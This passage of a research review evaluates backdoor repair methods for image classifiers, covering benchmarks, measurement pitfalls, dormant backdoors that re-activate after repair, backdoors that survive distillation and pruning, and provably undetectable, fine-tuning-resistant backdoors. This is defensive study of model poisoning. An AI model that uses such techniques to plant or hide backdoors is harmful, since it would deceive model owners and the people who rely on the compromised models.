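| FT-SAM | 8.35% to 11.83% | 72.40% to 75.98% |
| NFT | 4.41% to 5.18% | 80.51% to 83.58% |

AWM does far worse here than in Chai and Chen's own tests, where ten images were enough to bring all five backdoors below 11%. The attacks and networks differ, but the gap is large enough to make the table's figures for rival methods doubtful.

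NFT preserves accuracy much better with 50 images than with ten. With 50, the network with the Input-Aware backdoor had an accuracy of 89.90% after repair, less than three points below its accuracy before repair.

Using one clean image per class, or 1,000 images in total, worked less well on ImageNet. Against a Trojan Attack backdoor, NFT left an ASR of 14.65% and lowered accuracy from 74.02% to 62.84%. Against an attack whose invisible trigger differs from image to image, it left an ASR of 17.43% and lowered accuracy from 74.38% to 61.03%.

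### Correct labels and difficult attacks

Karim and colleagues also measured label correction rates for six attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | ASR after NFT | Clean accuracy after NFT | Label correction rate, NFT | Label correction rate, FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.74% | 90.82% | 86.82% | 85.56% |
| Trojan Attack | 1.64% | 87.71% | 81.15% | 80.69% |
| Blended | 0.31% | 93.17% | 85.61% | 84.49% |
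| Stripes | 0.12% | 87.16% | 55.18% | 57.64% |
| Clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues | 1.04% | 90.37% | 86.23% | 82.04% |
| WaNet | 2.38% | 89.65% | 85.70% | 83.62% |

The striped trigger had the lowest ASR but also by far the lowest label correction rate. The repaired network assigned about 45% of the striped images to a class that was neither the target nor the true one. NFT beat FT-SAM on the other five attacks, mostly by one or two points. Karim and colleagues give identical figures for FT-SAM in their Fisher Information paper, which is therefore not a second test of FT-SAM.

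The composite attack was the hardest case by ASR. NFT cut its ASR from 93.20% to 21.60%. RNP did slightly better, at 17.72%, and the other competing methods left between 27.80% and 45.11%. The attack's trigger combines features that already occur in clean images, so there is no foreign pattern that the network could learn to ignore, and suppressing the features themselves would harm ordinary classification.

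An attacker who knows about NFT might try to hide the backdoor in the early layers, where the masks can change least. Karim and colleagues tested this by training a clean network, freezing its last five convolutional layers and retraining the rest on poisoned data. With 30% of the data poisoned, the backdoors had ASRs of 49% to 59%, and clean accuracy fell to between 66% and 73%. With 75% poisoned, ASR passed 93%, but accuracy fell to about 25%, which any owner would notice, so this way around NFT is unattractive. Karim and colleagues did not test an attacker who trains the backdoor on blended images, which would target MixUp more directly.

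NFT also weakened backdoors in video classifiers, 3D shape classifiers and networks that detect several objects in a picture, though it usually left more of the backdoor than it did on CIFAR-10. For video, it reduced the ASR from about 80% to 13.3% on one dataset and 9.4% on another. Sentences have no pixels to blend, so for translation and dialogue models Karim and colleagues deleted random words or paraphrased the input.

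### A later test by another group

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* includes a much less favourable test of NFT, covering 288 combinations of eight attacks, four network architectures, three datasets and three poisoning rates (1%, 5% and 10%). The table gives the median ASR for different numbers of clean images per class.

| Method | 2 images | 10 images | 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
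| Fine-Pruning | 29.5% | 6.0% | 12.4% |
| ANP | 51.4% | 25.2% | 16.7% |
| NFT | 48.6% | 52.0% | 34.5% |
| FT-SAM | 4.6% | 4.8% | 3.3% |

With 100 images per class, twice as many as in the main CIFAR-10 tests of Karim and colleagues, NFT still left a median ASR about ten times that of FT-SAM. It also did worse than Fine-Pruning, which dates from 2018. NFT's median label correction rate was 41% of the model's original clean accuracy, compared with 84.5% for FT-SAM. A model that started at 90% clean accuracy would classify about 37% of triggered images correctly after NFT and 76% after FT-SAM. With only two images per class, NFT preserved accuracy better than FT-SAM, with a median loss of 8.6% of the original accuracy compared with 19.0%.

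The paper proposes a competing pruning method, so its authors had no incentive to tune NFT well. But FT-SAM was also a competitor, and it did very well in the same test. Differences in the networks and attacks tested probably explain part of the gap. Karim and colleagues used poisoning rates of 5% or more, and even plain fine-tuning worked against their backdoors. They also concluded that NFT works regardless of architecture, but in the later test its results varied widely between architectures.

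There is little other evidence. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses, but they drew almost all of them from nine conferences, which did not include the European Conference on Computer Vision, where NFT appeared. On the present evidence, NFT is a fast repair that works on some backdoored networks, but its 2024 lead over FT-SAM has not held up in the one broad test by another group.

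## What published results show and what repair costs

NFT's two sets of results differ so much because a method's success depends on the networks, attacks, data and settings in the test. Wu and colleagues built BackdoorBench to hold these choices fixed. It includes software for 20 attacks and 32 defenses, and different researchers can download the same backdoored networks from its website to repair.

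### BackdoorBench and its rating

In their main comparison, Wu and colleagues tested 12 attacks against 16 defenses on four datasets, four network architectures and five poisoning rates between 0.1% and 10%. They report results for 11,492 of the 15,360 possible combinations. They rank these results by defense effectiveness rate (DER), which weighs the fall in ASR against any fall in clean accuracy.

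A repair that does nothing scores 0.5. A repair that cut a ten-class network's ASR from 99% to 0% and its accuracy from 94% to 10%, no better than guessing, would score (0.99 − 0.84 + 1) / 2 = 0.575. That is higher than the score for doing nothing, which leaves the network usable. The rating also counts any rise in accuracy as zero, so adding three points of accuracy doesn't improve a repair's score.

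With a ResNet-18 and a 5% poisoning rate, most defenses weakened the backdoor without a large fall in clean accuracy. Nearly all of them did well against BadNets. Most defenses had a low DER against the equally old blended trigger on all four datasets. DER also fell sharply on Tiny ImageNet, the dataset with the most classes.

The results also fit Min and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning works better at a poisoning rate of 10% than at 5%. For plain fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) and Neural Cleanse, the attack success rate (ASR) after repair first rose with the poisoning rate and then dropped steeply. Wu and colleagues suggest that a heavily poisoned network fits clean images less well, so fine-tuning has more error to correct and changes the weights more. They checked this on Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, where the network before repair classified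 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly at a poisoning rate of 5% but only 92% at 10%.

That example may be a special case. A clean-label attack poisons only images of the target class, and each class makes up 10% of CIFAR-10. Poisoning 10% of the dataset therefore leaves no unaltered training images of the target class, which could by itself explain the lower accuracy. Dirty-label attacks take their images from many classes, so they don't have this effect.

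### How papers test their defenses

Most papers design their own tests. Abad and colleagues reviewed the test designs in 183 papers, which cover defenses of all kinds, nearly 60% of which act after training. About 73% of the papers tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. About 58% considered an attacker who knows about the defense. About 5% reported running time, and fewer than half reported clean accuracy, though some of these defenses only detect backdoors and so have no repaired model to measure.

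Abad and colleagues then tested 16 defenses in more than 3,000 experiments, which took over 170 days of computing time. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, four architectures, five attacks and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. They also applied the defenses to networks without backdoors. They ran every defense with the default settings in its published code.

Success on one dataset was a poor predictor of success on another. On CIFAR-100, NAD gave the best results overall, with an ASR of about 25% and a clean accuracy between the mid-60s and mid-70s on convolutional networks. On ImageNet, NAD and I-BAU severely reduced accuracy on every architecture. Only Metasift, which acts on the training data before training, worked there, keeping accuracy between about 66% and 80% and ASR at 1% or less. On CIFAR-100, however, Metasift reduced average accuracy to about 12%.

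Results also varied between identical runs. Abad and colleagues tested each defense ten times against BadNets on CIFAR-100 with a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of them, so a low ASR from a single run may be luck.

Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably made several defenses look worse than they are. I-BAU is probably one of them. Its average accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 38% to 40% at every poisoning rate and 39.6% on the networks without a backdoor, so the low accuracy had little to do with removing one. Most papers in the review don't discuss how their defense affects a clean model, and Abad and colleagues recommend reporting this.

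### Where the clean images come from

Researchers usually take the clean set from the same dataset that trained the network. The owner of a downloaded model may have to collect pictures from the web instead. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* compares several sources:

- Seen images: clean images that the network was trained on. The researchers knew which images were poisoned, so they could pick these without error.
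- Reserved images: images from the same dataset that they had held back from training.
- Brightness-changed images: images with a change in lighting that the network had not met during training.
- Synthetic images: the output of an image generator.
- External images: for CIFAR-10, suitable pictures from ImageNet, shrunk to the same size.

The researchers tested seven repair methods against seven attacks at a poisoning rate of 10% and ran each experiment five times. Each clean set was 5% as large as the original training set.

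The table gives clean accuracy after repair for four of the methods on a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor. The last column shows the effect of the proposed remedy.

| Method | Reserved images | External images | External images, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 89.03% | 82.74% | 86.48% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 88.72% | 76.42% | 85.06% |
| FT-SAM | 90.20% | 79.66% | 86.99% |
| SAU | 86.79% | 79.87% | 83.98% |

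The attack success rate was below 2% in every case, so the source of the images affected only accuracy here. Plain fine-tuning lost twelve points of accuracy and ANP lost about six. ANP changes less of the network, so repair with unfamiliar images can overwrite less of what the network has learned.

Seen images can be a disadvantage against other attacks. They preserved accuracy best with every method, but fine-tuning on them did little against the blended trigger, and unseen images weakened that backdoor more. The researchers think that unseen images push the weights further from their backdoored state, which is what FST and D3 are designed to do. Unseen images don't help reliably, and for backdoors that seen images already removed well, they sometimes made ASR vary more from run to run.

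The proposed remedy, Guided Input Calibration, adjusts the images before the repair. For each image x with true label y, it looks for a small change ε that minimises

loss( f(x + ε), y )

where f is the backdoored network and no pixel may change by more than 0.1. A network is usually most confident about images like those it was trained on, so changes that raise its confidence should make an outside picture look more familiar to it. The paper also has a theorem, for two classes, that limits how far the features of a calibrated image can lie from those of a training image with the same confidence. That limit is small only when the network is almost as confident as its features allow, so the experiments are the better evidence.

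Using a backdoored network as the guide could make the repair reinforce the backdoor, because one quick way to raise the network's confidence on a target-class image is to add something like the trigger. The limit on ε is meant to prevent this, and the researchers report that the calibrated images did not resemble poisoned ones. For FT-SAM with external images, calibration raised ASR only from 0.80% to 1.31%.

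Calibration recovers only part of the lost accuracy when the synthetic images are a poor match. On Tiny ImageNet, FT-SAM with synthetic images left the BadNets network at 15.39% accuracy. Calibration raised this to 39.62%, but a network of the same type trained normally on clean data reaches about 58%.

### Settings that depend on the trigger

Most repair methods have a setting, such as ANP's pruning threshold, that trades accuracy against removal of the backdoor. Researchers can choose the threshold that gives the lowest attack success rate (ASR), but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't.

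*TARE*, a preprint from October 2026, reports that BackdoorBench chooses ANP's threshold by the ASR on test images. With this rule, ANP lowered accuracy by 2.49 points on average on CIFAR-10 networks without a working backdoor. With a rule that never uses ASR, the loss was 6.44 points. The researchers had predicted that the two losses would be within a point of each other.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) makes a similar choice when it compares a detector of anomalous inputs with seven BackdoorBench defenses. It reports the detector's results at the operating point with the highest DER, which a defender could not find because DER includes ASR. The paper also omits some of BackdoorBench's attack-dataset combinations because of problems with the data, so even a shared benchmark needs checking.

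### Losses in single classes

Clean accuracy can also hide damage to individual classes, because it averages over all of them. Song and colleagues measured this damage class by class in September 2026. Their "class-wise preservation loss" is a class's accuracy before repair minus its accuracy afterwards, or zero if the class improved.

Researchers used six methods (plain fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD, ANP, I-BAU and D3) to repair networks with BadNets, WaNet and Input-Aware backdoors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and German traffic signs. They ran each method three times with 5% of the training data. Among the versions of each repair with an attack success rate of at most 10%, they kept the one with the highest overall accuracy, and only then looked at the separate classes. A defender couldn't apply the attack success condition, and so couldn't expect to choose a repair as well as they did.

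The largest loss occurred when ANP repaired the BadNets network on CIFAR-100. Overall accuracy fell by 1.91 points, but one class lost 52 points on average. CIFAR-100 has 100 equally large classes, so the effect of that class on the average is

52 / 100 = 0.52 points

The remaining 1.39 points came from the other 99 classes. An owner who saw only the overall figure would probably accept the repair, even though the network no longer recognised about half of the test images it used to recognise in one class.

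The class that lost 52 points was the attacker's target class, and it was the worst affected in all three repetitions. A plausible explanation is that the neurons ANP removes to stop the trigger also help the network recognise genuine members of the target class. But an owner who checks only a suspected target would often miss the worst damage, because in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and method, the target class was never the worst affected. Different methods also tended to damage different classes. When Song and colleagues compared the worst-affected fifth of the classes between pairs of methods, the median overlap was 0.22, where 1 means identical sets and 0 means no class in common.

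Overall accuracy can rise even when one class loses many points, because gains in other classes offset the loss. D3 reduced the attack success rate of the Input-Aware backdoor on CIFAR-100 to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but the worst-affected class lost 25 points. For the same attack on traffic signs, I-BAU raised overall accuracy by 0.69 points, while the worst-affected class lost 25.19 points.

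Some of these losses may have nothing to do with backdoors. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, and any further training shifts some predictions, so the worst of 100 classes can lose a lot partly by chance. Plain fine-tuning, for example, lowered accuracy on the BadNets network's worst-affected class by 13.67 points, but overall accuracy by only 0.58. On CIFAR-10, which has 1,000 test images per class, the worst-class losses were smaller, between 0.75 and 18 points. Song and colleagues did not repair any networks without a backdoor, which would have shown how much accuracy a class loses anyway. But a loss of 52 points in three repetitions is too large and too consistent to be chance.

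An owner can check for such losses without knowing the trigger, but a reliable check needs enough test images that were not used in the repair. A clean set with 5% of CIFAR-100 has about 25 images per class, and these were already used for training during the repair.

### What repair costs a model without a backdoor

*TARE* adds the missing comparison for overall accuracy. For each backdoored network, the researchers train a twin with the same architecture, training schedule and random seed, but with the original images in place of the poisoned ones. They then run the same repair on both networks and call the accuracy the twin loses the "tare", after the weight of an empty container, which a scale subtracts to find the weight of the contents.

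BackdoorBench's software does not run without poisoned data, so most twins had up to ten poisoned images among 50,000. The researchers accepted a twin only if the trigger's attack success rate was below 5%. In a check, using twins with no poisoned images changed the tare by at most 0.35 points.

The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, for BadNets on CIFAR-10. The average includes only the random seeds for which the repair reduced ASR to 5% or less. The researchers trained eleven pairs of networks, and Neural Cleanse met this condition on eight of them.

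| Method | Loss, backdoored network | Loss, twin |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-Pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

All seven methods lowered the twins' accuracy, by between 0.13 points for plain fine-tuning and 5.70 for I-BAU. Neural Cleanse changes a network only if it detects a backdoor, but it wrongly detected backdoors in one in five of the eleven twins, and repairing those lowered their accuracy by 2.71 points on average.

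SAU and I-BAU reduced the twins' accuracy more than the backdoored networks' because poisoning had already lowered the latter by 2.06 points, leaving less to lose. For the same reason, the difference between the two losses doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by removing the backdoor. Averaged over the seven methods, the backdoored networks lost 0.36 points more than their twins during repair but ended up 2.42 points less accurate than them. *TARE* reports both figures but doesn't establish how much of either comes from the removal.

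For an owner who repairs every downloaded model as a precaution, the loss on clean models matters most. If a share p of the models have a backdoor, the expected loss is

(1 − p) · (loss on a clean model) + p · (loss on a backdoored model)

If one model in a hundred has a backdoor, the figures in the table give an average loss per model of 0.99 × 5.70 + 0.01 × 3.85, or about 5.7 points, for I-BAU and about 0.14 points for plain fine-tuning.

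A repair may have little downside only because it does little. The researchers also tested plain fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD against four other attacks on CIFAR-10, including the blended trigger, at a poisoning rate of 10%. The three methods reduced the attack success rate to 5% or less in only one of 69 cases. Zhu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues also found that fine-tuning failed against the blended trigger at the same poisoning rate, so the better result from Karim and colleagues looks like the exception.

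The loss in accuracy also depends on how many clean images the defender has. In another experiment in *TARE*, Fine-Pruning lowered a clean network's accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the training data and by 0.28 points with all of it. Accuracy losses are therefore not directly comparable between papers that used clean sets of different sizes.

### When repair seems to improve the model

Some papers report that repair raises clean accuracy. *TARE* traces some of these gains to how BackdoorBench schedules the learning rate, the size of the steps in training. Training normally starts with large steps and ends with small ones, which let the network settle into a better solution. BackdoorBench trains most of its networks for 100 epochs with a learning rate that falls gradually. For WaNet, the Input-Aware attack and BppAttack, the schedule first lowers the rate at epoch 100, when training on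 CIFAR-10 is already over. The attacks' original code has the same schedule but trains for 600 to 1,000 epochs.

These networks therefore start out less accurate than they should be. A repair that includes fine-tuning with a falling learning rate partly finishes their training, and the improvement can outweigh any damage from the repair.

To test this, the researchers swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets and changed nothing else. The table shows the results for the twins, which have no working backdoor. The loss is an average over plain fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD, and a negative loss is a gain.

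| Training set-up | Learning rate | Accuracy before repair | Loss from repair, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, as supplied | Never falls | 91.50% | −1.84 |
| WaNet, changed | Falls | 94.18% | 0.78 |
| BadNets, as supplied | Falls | 93.71% | 0.50 |
| BadNets, changed | Never falls | 91.09% | −2.08 |

The gain followed the schedule in both directions, whichever attack the network was paired with, and did so in 131 of 132 combinations of random seed and method. Since the twins have no working backdoor, the gains can't come from removing one. The experiment is convincing because changing a single setting reverses the result both ways.

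An owner who receives an undertrained network does benefit from these accuracy gains, but they are misleading when a paper presents them as evidence that removing a backdoor does not reduce accuracy. DER makes the problem harder to notice because it records every gain as zero.

The researchers looked for claims that depend on these networks in 48 papers that propose defenses and cite BackdoorBench. They found two clear cases. One is TSBD, for which Lin and colleagues emphasise that the repaired networks were slightly more accurate on average than the unrepaired ones. That average includes attacks with the faulty schedule, and the gain becomes a loss if those attacks are excluded or if properly trained networks are the reference. When the researchers ran TSBD on clean twins, it raised accuracy by 1.11 points on those trained with the WaNet schedule and lowered it by 2.59 points on those trained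 with the ordinary one. The other case is CGD, whose paper reports a 3.4% improvement on WaNet. CGD raised the accuracy of clean twins by 2.43 points with the WaNet schedule and lowered it by 0.41 points with the ordinary one.

The finding does not overturn BackdoorBench's rankings. All methods that repair a WaNet network start from the same accuracy, so undertraining affects them all. With the corrected schedule, 3 of 28 pairs of methods swapped places in the DER ranking for WaNet, and the researchers could not distinguish any of these swaps from random variation. Comparisons between attacks and averages over several attacks are less reliable.

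*TARE* is an unreviewed preprint, and its code and data are available only on request. The researchers wrote down many of their predictions before running the experiments, but kept the record themselves instead of using a public registry. They report the predictions that failed, including all four for the test at a 1% poisoning rate, which they counted as failures because the attacks mostly did not work. One person read the 48 papers, and nobody checked the judgements. The main experiments use only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a few convolutional networks, so the size of the losses may be different for larger images or other architectures.

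The control is also a tool for researchers rather than owners, because building an exact twin requires knowing which training images the attacker poisoned. A separately trained clean network with the same architecture and training schedule can replace the twin. For plain fine-tuning, NAD, Fine-Pruning and SAU, this substitute was off by 0.12 to 0.68 points on average. That is accurate enough to detect the false gains on undertrained networks, but not to measure a loss as small as fine-tuning's 0.13 points. For ANP, I-BAU and Neural Cleanse, the error was at least 1.58 points, because the results of these repairs vary much more between runs.

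## Whether the backdoor is gone after repair

A low ASR after repair may mean that the backdoor is gone and the model is no closer to having one than a model trained on clean data. But the backdoor may instead be dormant, meaning the weights still hold much of what the model learned from the poisoned images, and a small change to the weights or the trigger brings the attack back. The difference matters if the owner plans to train the model further or if the attacker may vary the trigger.

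### Training the repaired model a little further

One way to tell the two cases apart is to measure how quickly a repaired model relearns its backdoor. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), mostly the same researchers who developed Feature Shift Tuning (FST), did this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They trained repaired networks for five more epochs on a small set of images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. They used so few of these that a clean network barely learned the backdoor, so a repaired network that learns it much faster has probably kept something from the original attack.

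They tested five repair methods and, for reference, exact purification, which uses the attacker's real trigger. The table shows average ASRs for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%. The four attacks are BadNets, a blended trigger, Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, and SSBA, whose faint trigger differs from image to image.

| Network | ASR before further training | ASR after further training | Range across the four attacks |
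|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired with ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% | 54.9% to 100% |
| Repaired with I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% | 94.0% to 100% |
| Repaired with FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% | 72.2% to 100% |
| Repaired with FST | 0.7% | 93.9% | 85.5% to 100% |
| Repaired with BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% | 68.6% to 100% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% | 0.4% to 4.9% |
| Clean network | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% to 8.1% |

All five repairs look successful in the first column, but all five networks relearned most of the backdoor with further training. FST had the lowest ASR before that training and the second highest after it, so a very low ASR doesn't show that a repair will last. The exact purification result shows that a lasting repair is possible, at least for a defender who knows the trigger.

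The backdoor did not always come back. On a larger ResNet-50, the attack success rate (ASR) of the clean-label attack rose only to 18.0% after FT-SAM and 23.7% after I-BAU. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the ASR of the blended trigger stayed at 0.8% on a ResNet-18 repaired with ANP.

This kind of further training is mainly a way to test whether the backdoor is gone, because an attacker can't normally change the weights of a model that someone else is using. An owner could still restore the backdoor by accident, for example by updating the model with new data from the same poisoned source.

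Min and colleagues also tested an attacker who can't change the weights but can alter the triggered images. These alterations raised ASR on repaired CIFAR-10 networks by 66.13 percentage points on average but had little effect on a clean network. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first version of the alterations fooled clean networks too, and the researchers then added a penalty for fooling the exactly purified network, their stand-in for a clean one. Alterations prepared for one repair method worked less well on the others, with an average ASR of 32.1%.

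### Distance from the backdoored weights

To explain why exact purification lasts, Min and colleagues linearly interpolated between the backdoored and repaired weights and examined the resulting networks, much as Wei and colleagues did for D3. With the five ordinary repairs, the attack success rate (ASR) tended to climb above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture, whereas with exact purification it stayed low until they made up more than 80%.

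Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary repairs stop too early. Once training reaches weights at which the trigger fails, nothing moves those weights further from the backdoored model. A few epochs of training back toward that model are enough to undo the repair.

Moving the weights far from their old values doesn't by itself make a repair hard to undo, though. FST pushes the last layer away from its old weights, yet its repairs were among the easiest to undo. If the earlier layers still respond to the trigger, the new last layer may only need to learn to link that response to the attacker's label, which takes very little data.

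### Path-Aware Minimization

The remedy that Min and colleagues propose, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), is meant to imitate exact purification without the real trigger. It trains on clean images and on the triggered images that BTI-DBF generates, all with their true labels. BTI-DBF's own repair does the same and failed the test above, so PAM changes the training as well. It minimises

loss( f(W + ρ · D/‖D‖; x), y ), with D = W₀ − W

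where W₀ holds the backdoored weights, W holds the current ones, and ρ is the length of a step back towards W₀. PAM computes the gradient after this step back but applies it to the current weights.

Suppose a network has two weights, which were (0, 0) in the backdoored model and are now (3, 4). Then D is (−3, −4) and has length 5. With ρ = 0.5, PAM moves 0.5 along D to (2.7, 3.6), computes the gradient there, and uses it to update (3, 4). The backdoor is usually stronger at (2.7, 3.6), so the gradient there can still help remove it after the trigger has stopped working at (3, 4).

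FT-SAM also computes its gradient at shifted weights, but it shifts them in the direction that raises the loss most. When the researchers combined this kind of shift with BTI-DBF's images, further training brought every backdoor back to an ASR of at least 92%, so the direction of the shift seems to matter.

In the test from the table, PAM left an average ASR of 2.2%, which rose to 4.6% after further training. Clean accuracy fell from 94.57% to 92.68%. Min and colleagues write that the average ASR after further training stays below 4.5% on all three of their datasets, but their results for Tiny ImageNet average 7.48%, with one attack at 14.26%. Clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet also fell, from 73.10% to 68.23%.

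The researchers also varied ρ alone, using the blended trigger on CIFAR-10:

| ρ | Clean accuracy after repair | ASR after repair | ASR after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.03% | 6.33% | 33.29% |
| 0.3 | 93.64% | 2.07% | 10.06% |
| 0.5 | 93.34% | 1.67% | 2.69% |
| 0.7 | 92.12% | 0.50% | 2.62% |
| 0.9 | 91.99% | 1.00% | 0.30% |

This is better evidence for their explanation than the straight-line experiment, because a longer step back made the repair last longer with everything else held constant. Lengthening the step also lowered accuracy, by about two points between the smallest and largest values.

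Min and colleagues used different values of ρ for different attacks on CIFAR-10, which a real defender couldn't do. They suggest choosing a value that keeps clean accuracy above a set limit, such as 92%, which can be done without the trigger. PAM also depends on BTI-DBF's search, so it may fail against a trigger that the search can't imitate.

### What remains in the activations

Another approach is to compare the inner workings of a repaired network with those of the backdoored one. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) defines a "backdoor existence coefficient" for this comparison. Zhu and Wu also worked on FT-SAM, one of the methods tested in the paper.

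They first pick out the neurons in each layer of the backdoored network that react most to the trigger. They then record how these neurons respond to triggered images in three networks: the backdoored one, the repaired one and a clean one. A standard similarity measure S, which is 1 for identical responses, compares the recordings. For each layer, the coefficient is

( S(repaired, backdoored) − S(clean, backdoored) ) / ( 1 − S(clean, backdoored) )

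and the final figure is the average over all layers. The backdoored network scores 1 and the clean one 0. If the similarity to the backdoored network is 0.85 for the repaired network and 0.40 for the clean one, the coefficient is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

The researchers repaired backdoored networks with Neural Cleanse, Neural Attention Distillation, I-BAU, FT-SAM, SAU and FST. They found coefficients well above zero even where ASR was close to zero, and concluded that the backdoors were dormant. FST had a high coefficient, which fits its poor result in Min and colleagues' test. I-BAU, FT-SAM and SAU had relatively low coefficients.

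The coefficient probably overstates how much of the backdoor remains. A repaired network starts from the backdoored weights, so it may resemble the backdoored network in ways unrelated to the trigger, while a separately trained clean network lacks this resemblance. Repairing a network with the real trigger would show how much of the score comes from the shared starting weights, but none of the six methods does this. The coefficient and the relearning test also give conflicting results for I-BAU, whose backdoors came back most completely of all. An owner can't calculate the coefficient, because it requires the trigger, the backdoored network and a clean network.

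Zhu and colleagues then tested whether slightly altered triggers work on repaired networks. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and the six repairs, the average ASR was 17.0% for the original triggers and 93.92% for triggers altered with full knowledge of the repaired weights. The effect of the same kind of alteration on clean networks makes this weaker evidence of dormant backdoors than it appears.

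| Network and dataset | ASR, clean networks | ASR, repaired networks |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.33% | 67.14% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% |

In a clean network, which has no backdoor to reactivate, the altered trigger can only work as an ordinary universal adversarial perturbation. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the repaired networks were only nine points more vulnerable than the clean ones. When the attacker could only send queries, the difference was three points (59.93% against 56.98%). Most of the effect in that test therefore comes from a weakness that clean networks share. The 31-point gap on Tiny ImageNet is much better evidence that part of the backdoor remained.

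### A backdoor that survives distillation

Knowledge distillation seems to remove a backdoor more thoroughly. The owner trains a new network, the student, to imitate the outputs of the suspect network, the teacher, on clean images. The student inherits no weights from the teacher, and because clean images don't contain the trigger, training should never expose the student to the backdoor's effects.

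Distillation works against ordinary triggers. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) distilled backdoored ImageNet networks into smaller ones. When they distilled a ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18, the attack success rate fell from 99.11% to 0.11% for BadNets, from 99.89% to 0.10% for a blended trigger and from 99.98% to 0.09% for WaNet.

The backdoor survived distillation when its trigger was a pattern that already occurs in many clean images. The researchers tested two versions, one that uses a small region of the image and one that uses broad structure across the whole image. Their attack success rates (ASRs) in the student were 96.23% and 96.65%. With a smaller pair of networks, the rates were 94.83% and 98.96%, so the paper's claim that ASR stays above 96% is slightly too strong. The ResNet-18 students had clean accuracies of 68.52% and 70.08%, compared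 with 70.50% for a student of a clean teacher. The second drop is small enough that an owner would be unlikely to notice it.

Lee and colleagues attribute this to clean images that contain the natural pattern. The teacher responds to the pattern, and the student copies the response. The backdoor survived even when the distillation images came from a different collection of photographs. ASR fell to zero when the researchers removed the target class from the distillation images, but this result is less informative than it looks because a student that never learns about a class is unlikely to predict it.

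True labels can weaken the backdoor, but not reliably. The students learned partly from the teacher's outputs and partly from the true labels. When the researchers reduced the weight on the teacher's outputs from 0.7 to 0.5 in the smaller pair of networks, the ASR of the small-region version fell from 94.83% to 52.51%, but the other version still reached 94.82%.

The same kind of backdoor can also survive pruning. In the networks Lee and colleagues examined, the parts that contributed most to the backdoor were also active on clean images, unlike those behind ordinary triggers. Fine-Pruning, which removes inactive neurons, left an attack success rate of 100% for the broad version and 43.6% for the small-region version on a ResNet-50. A pruning method that uses only the weights removed the small-region version entirely but left the broad one at 99.9%. The study covers only vision models, and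 its attacker controls the labels in the teacher's training data, so the finding mainly concerns models from an untrusted supplier.

### Backdoors that a defender cannot detect

Some backdoors may be impossible for an owner to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Their proofs assume, as much of modern cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution.

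The first result applies to any classifier when the defender can only send it inputs. It relies on digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. Trigger synthesis is such a procedure, so it would fail here. Finding such an input remains infeasible even if the defender can read the weights, but they may then notice the part of the network that checks signatures and could cut it out.

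In the second result, the defender has the weights and the training data and still can't tell the two models apart. The proof covers two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, whose weights are random and stay fixed while training sets the output layer. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers. A customer could therefore have proof that the supplier ran the right algorithm on the right data and still receive a backdoored model, unless someone also checked the source of the randomness. For one kind of network, the proof assumes that problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and for the other, that it is hard to find a faint, sparse pattern hidden in random data.

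Goldwasser and colleagues also ask whether fine-tuning could disable an undetectable backdoor. They prove that every network has an equivalent of similar size, with one extra layer, that gradient descent can't change. The equivalent network is redundant enough that changing any single weight leaves the output the same. The gradient is therefore zero for every weight and every loss, so fine-tuning has no effect.

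This theorem is a serious obstacle to repairs that rely only on fine-tuning, but it has limits. An owner would notice that training doesn't change the model, which is suspicious. The theorem also covers only gradient steps on the existing weights, not pruning, or replacing a layer with new random weights as FST does. The paper proves persistence for the signature backdoors, but leaves it open for the backdoors that are undetectable even to a defender who can read the weights.

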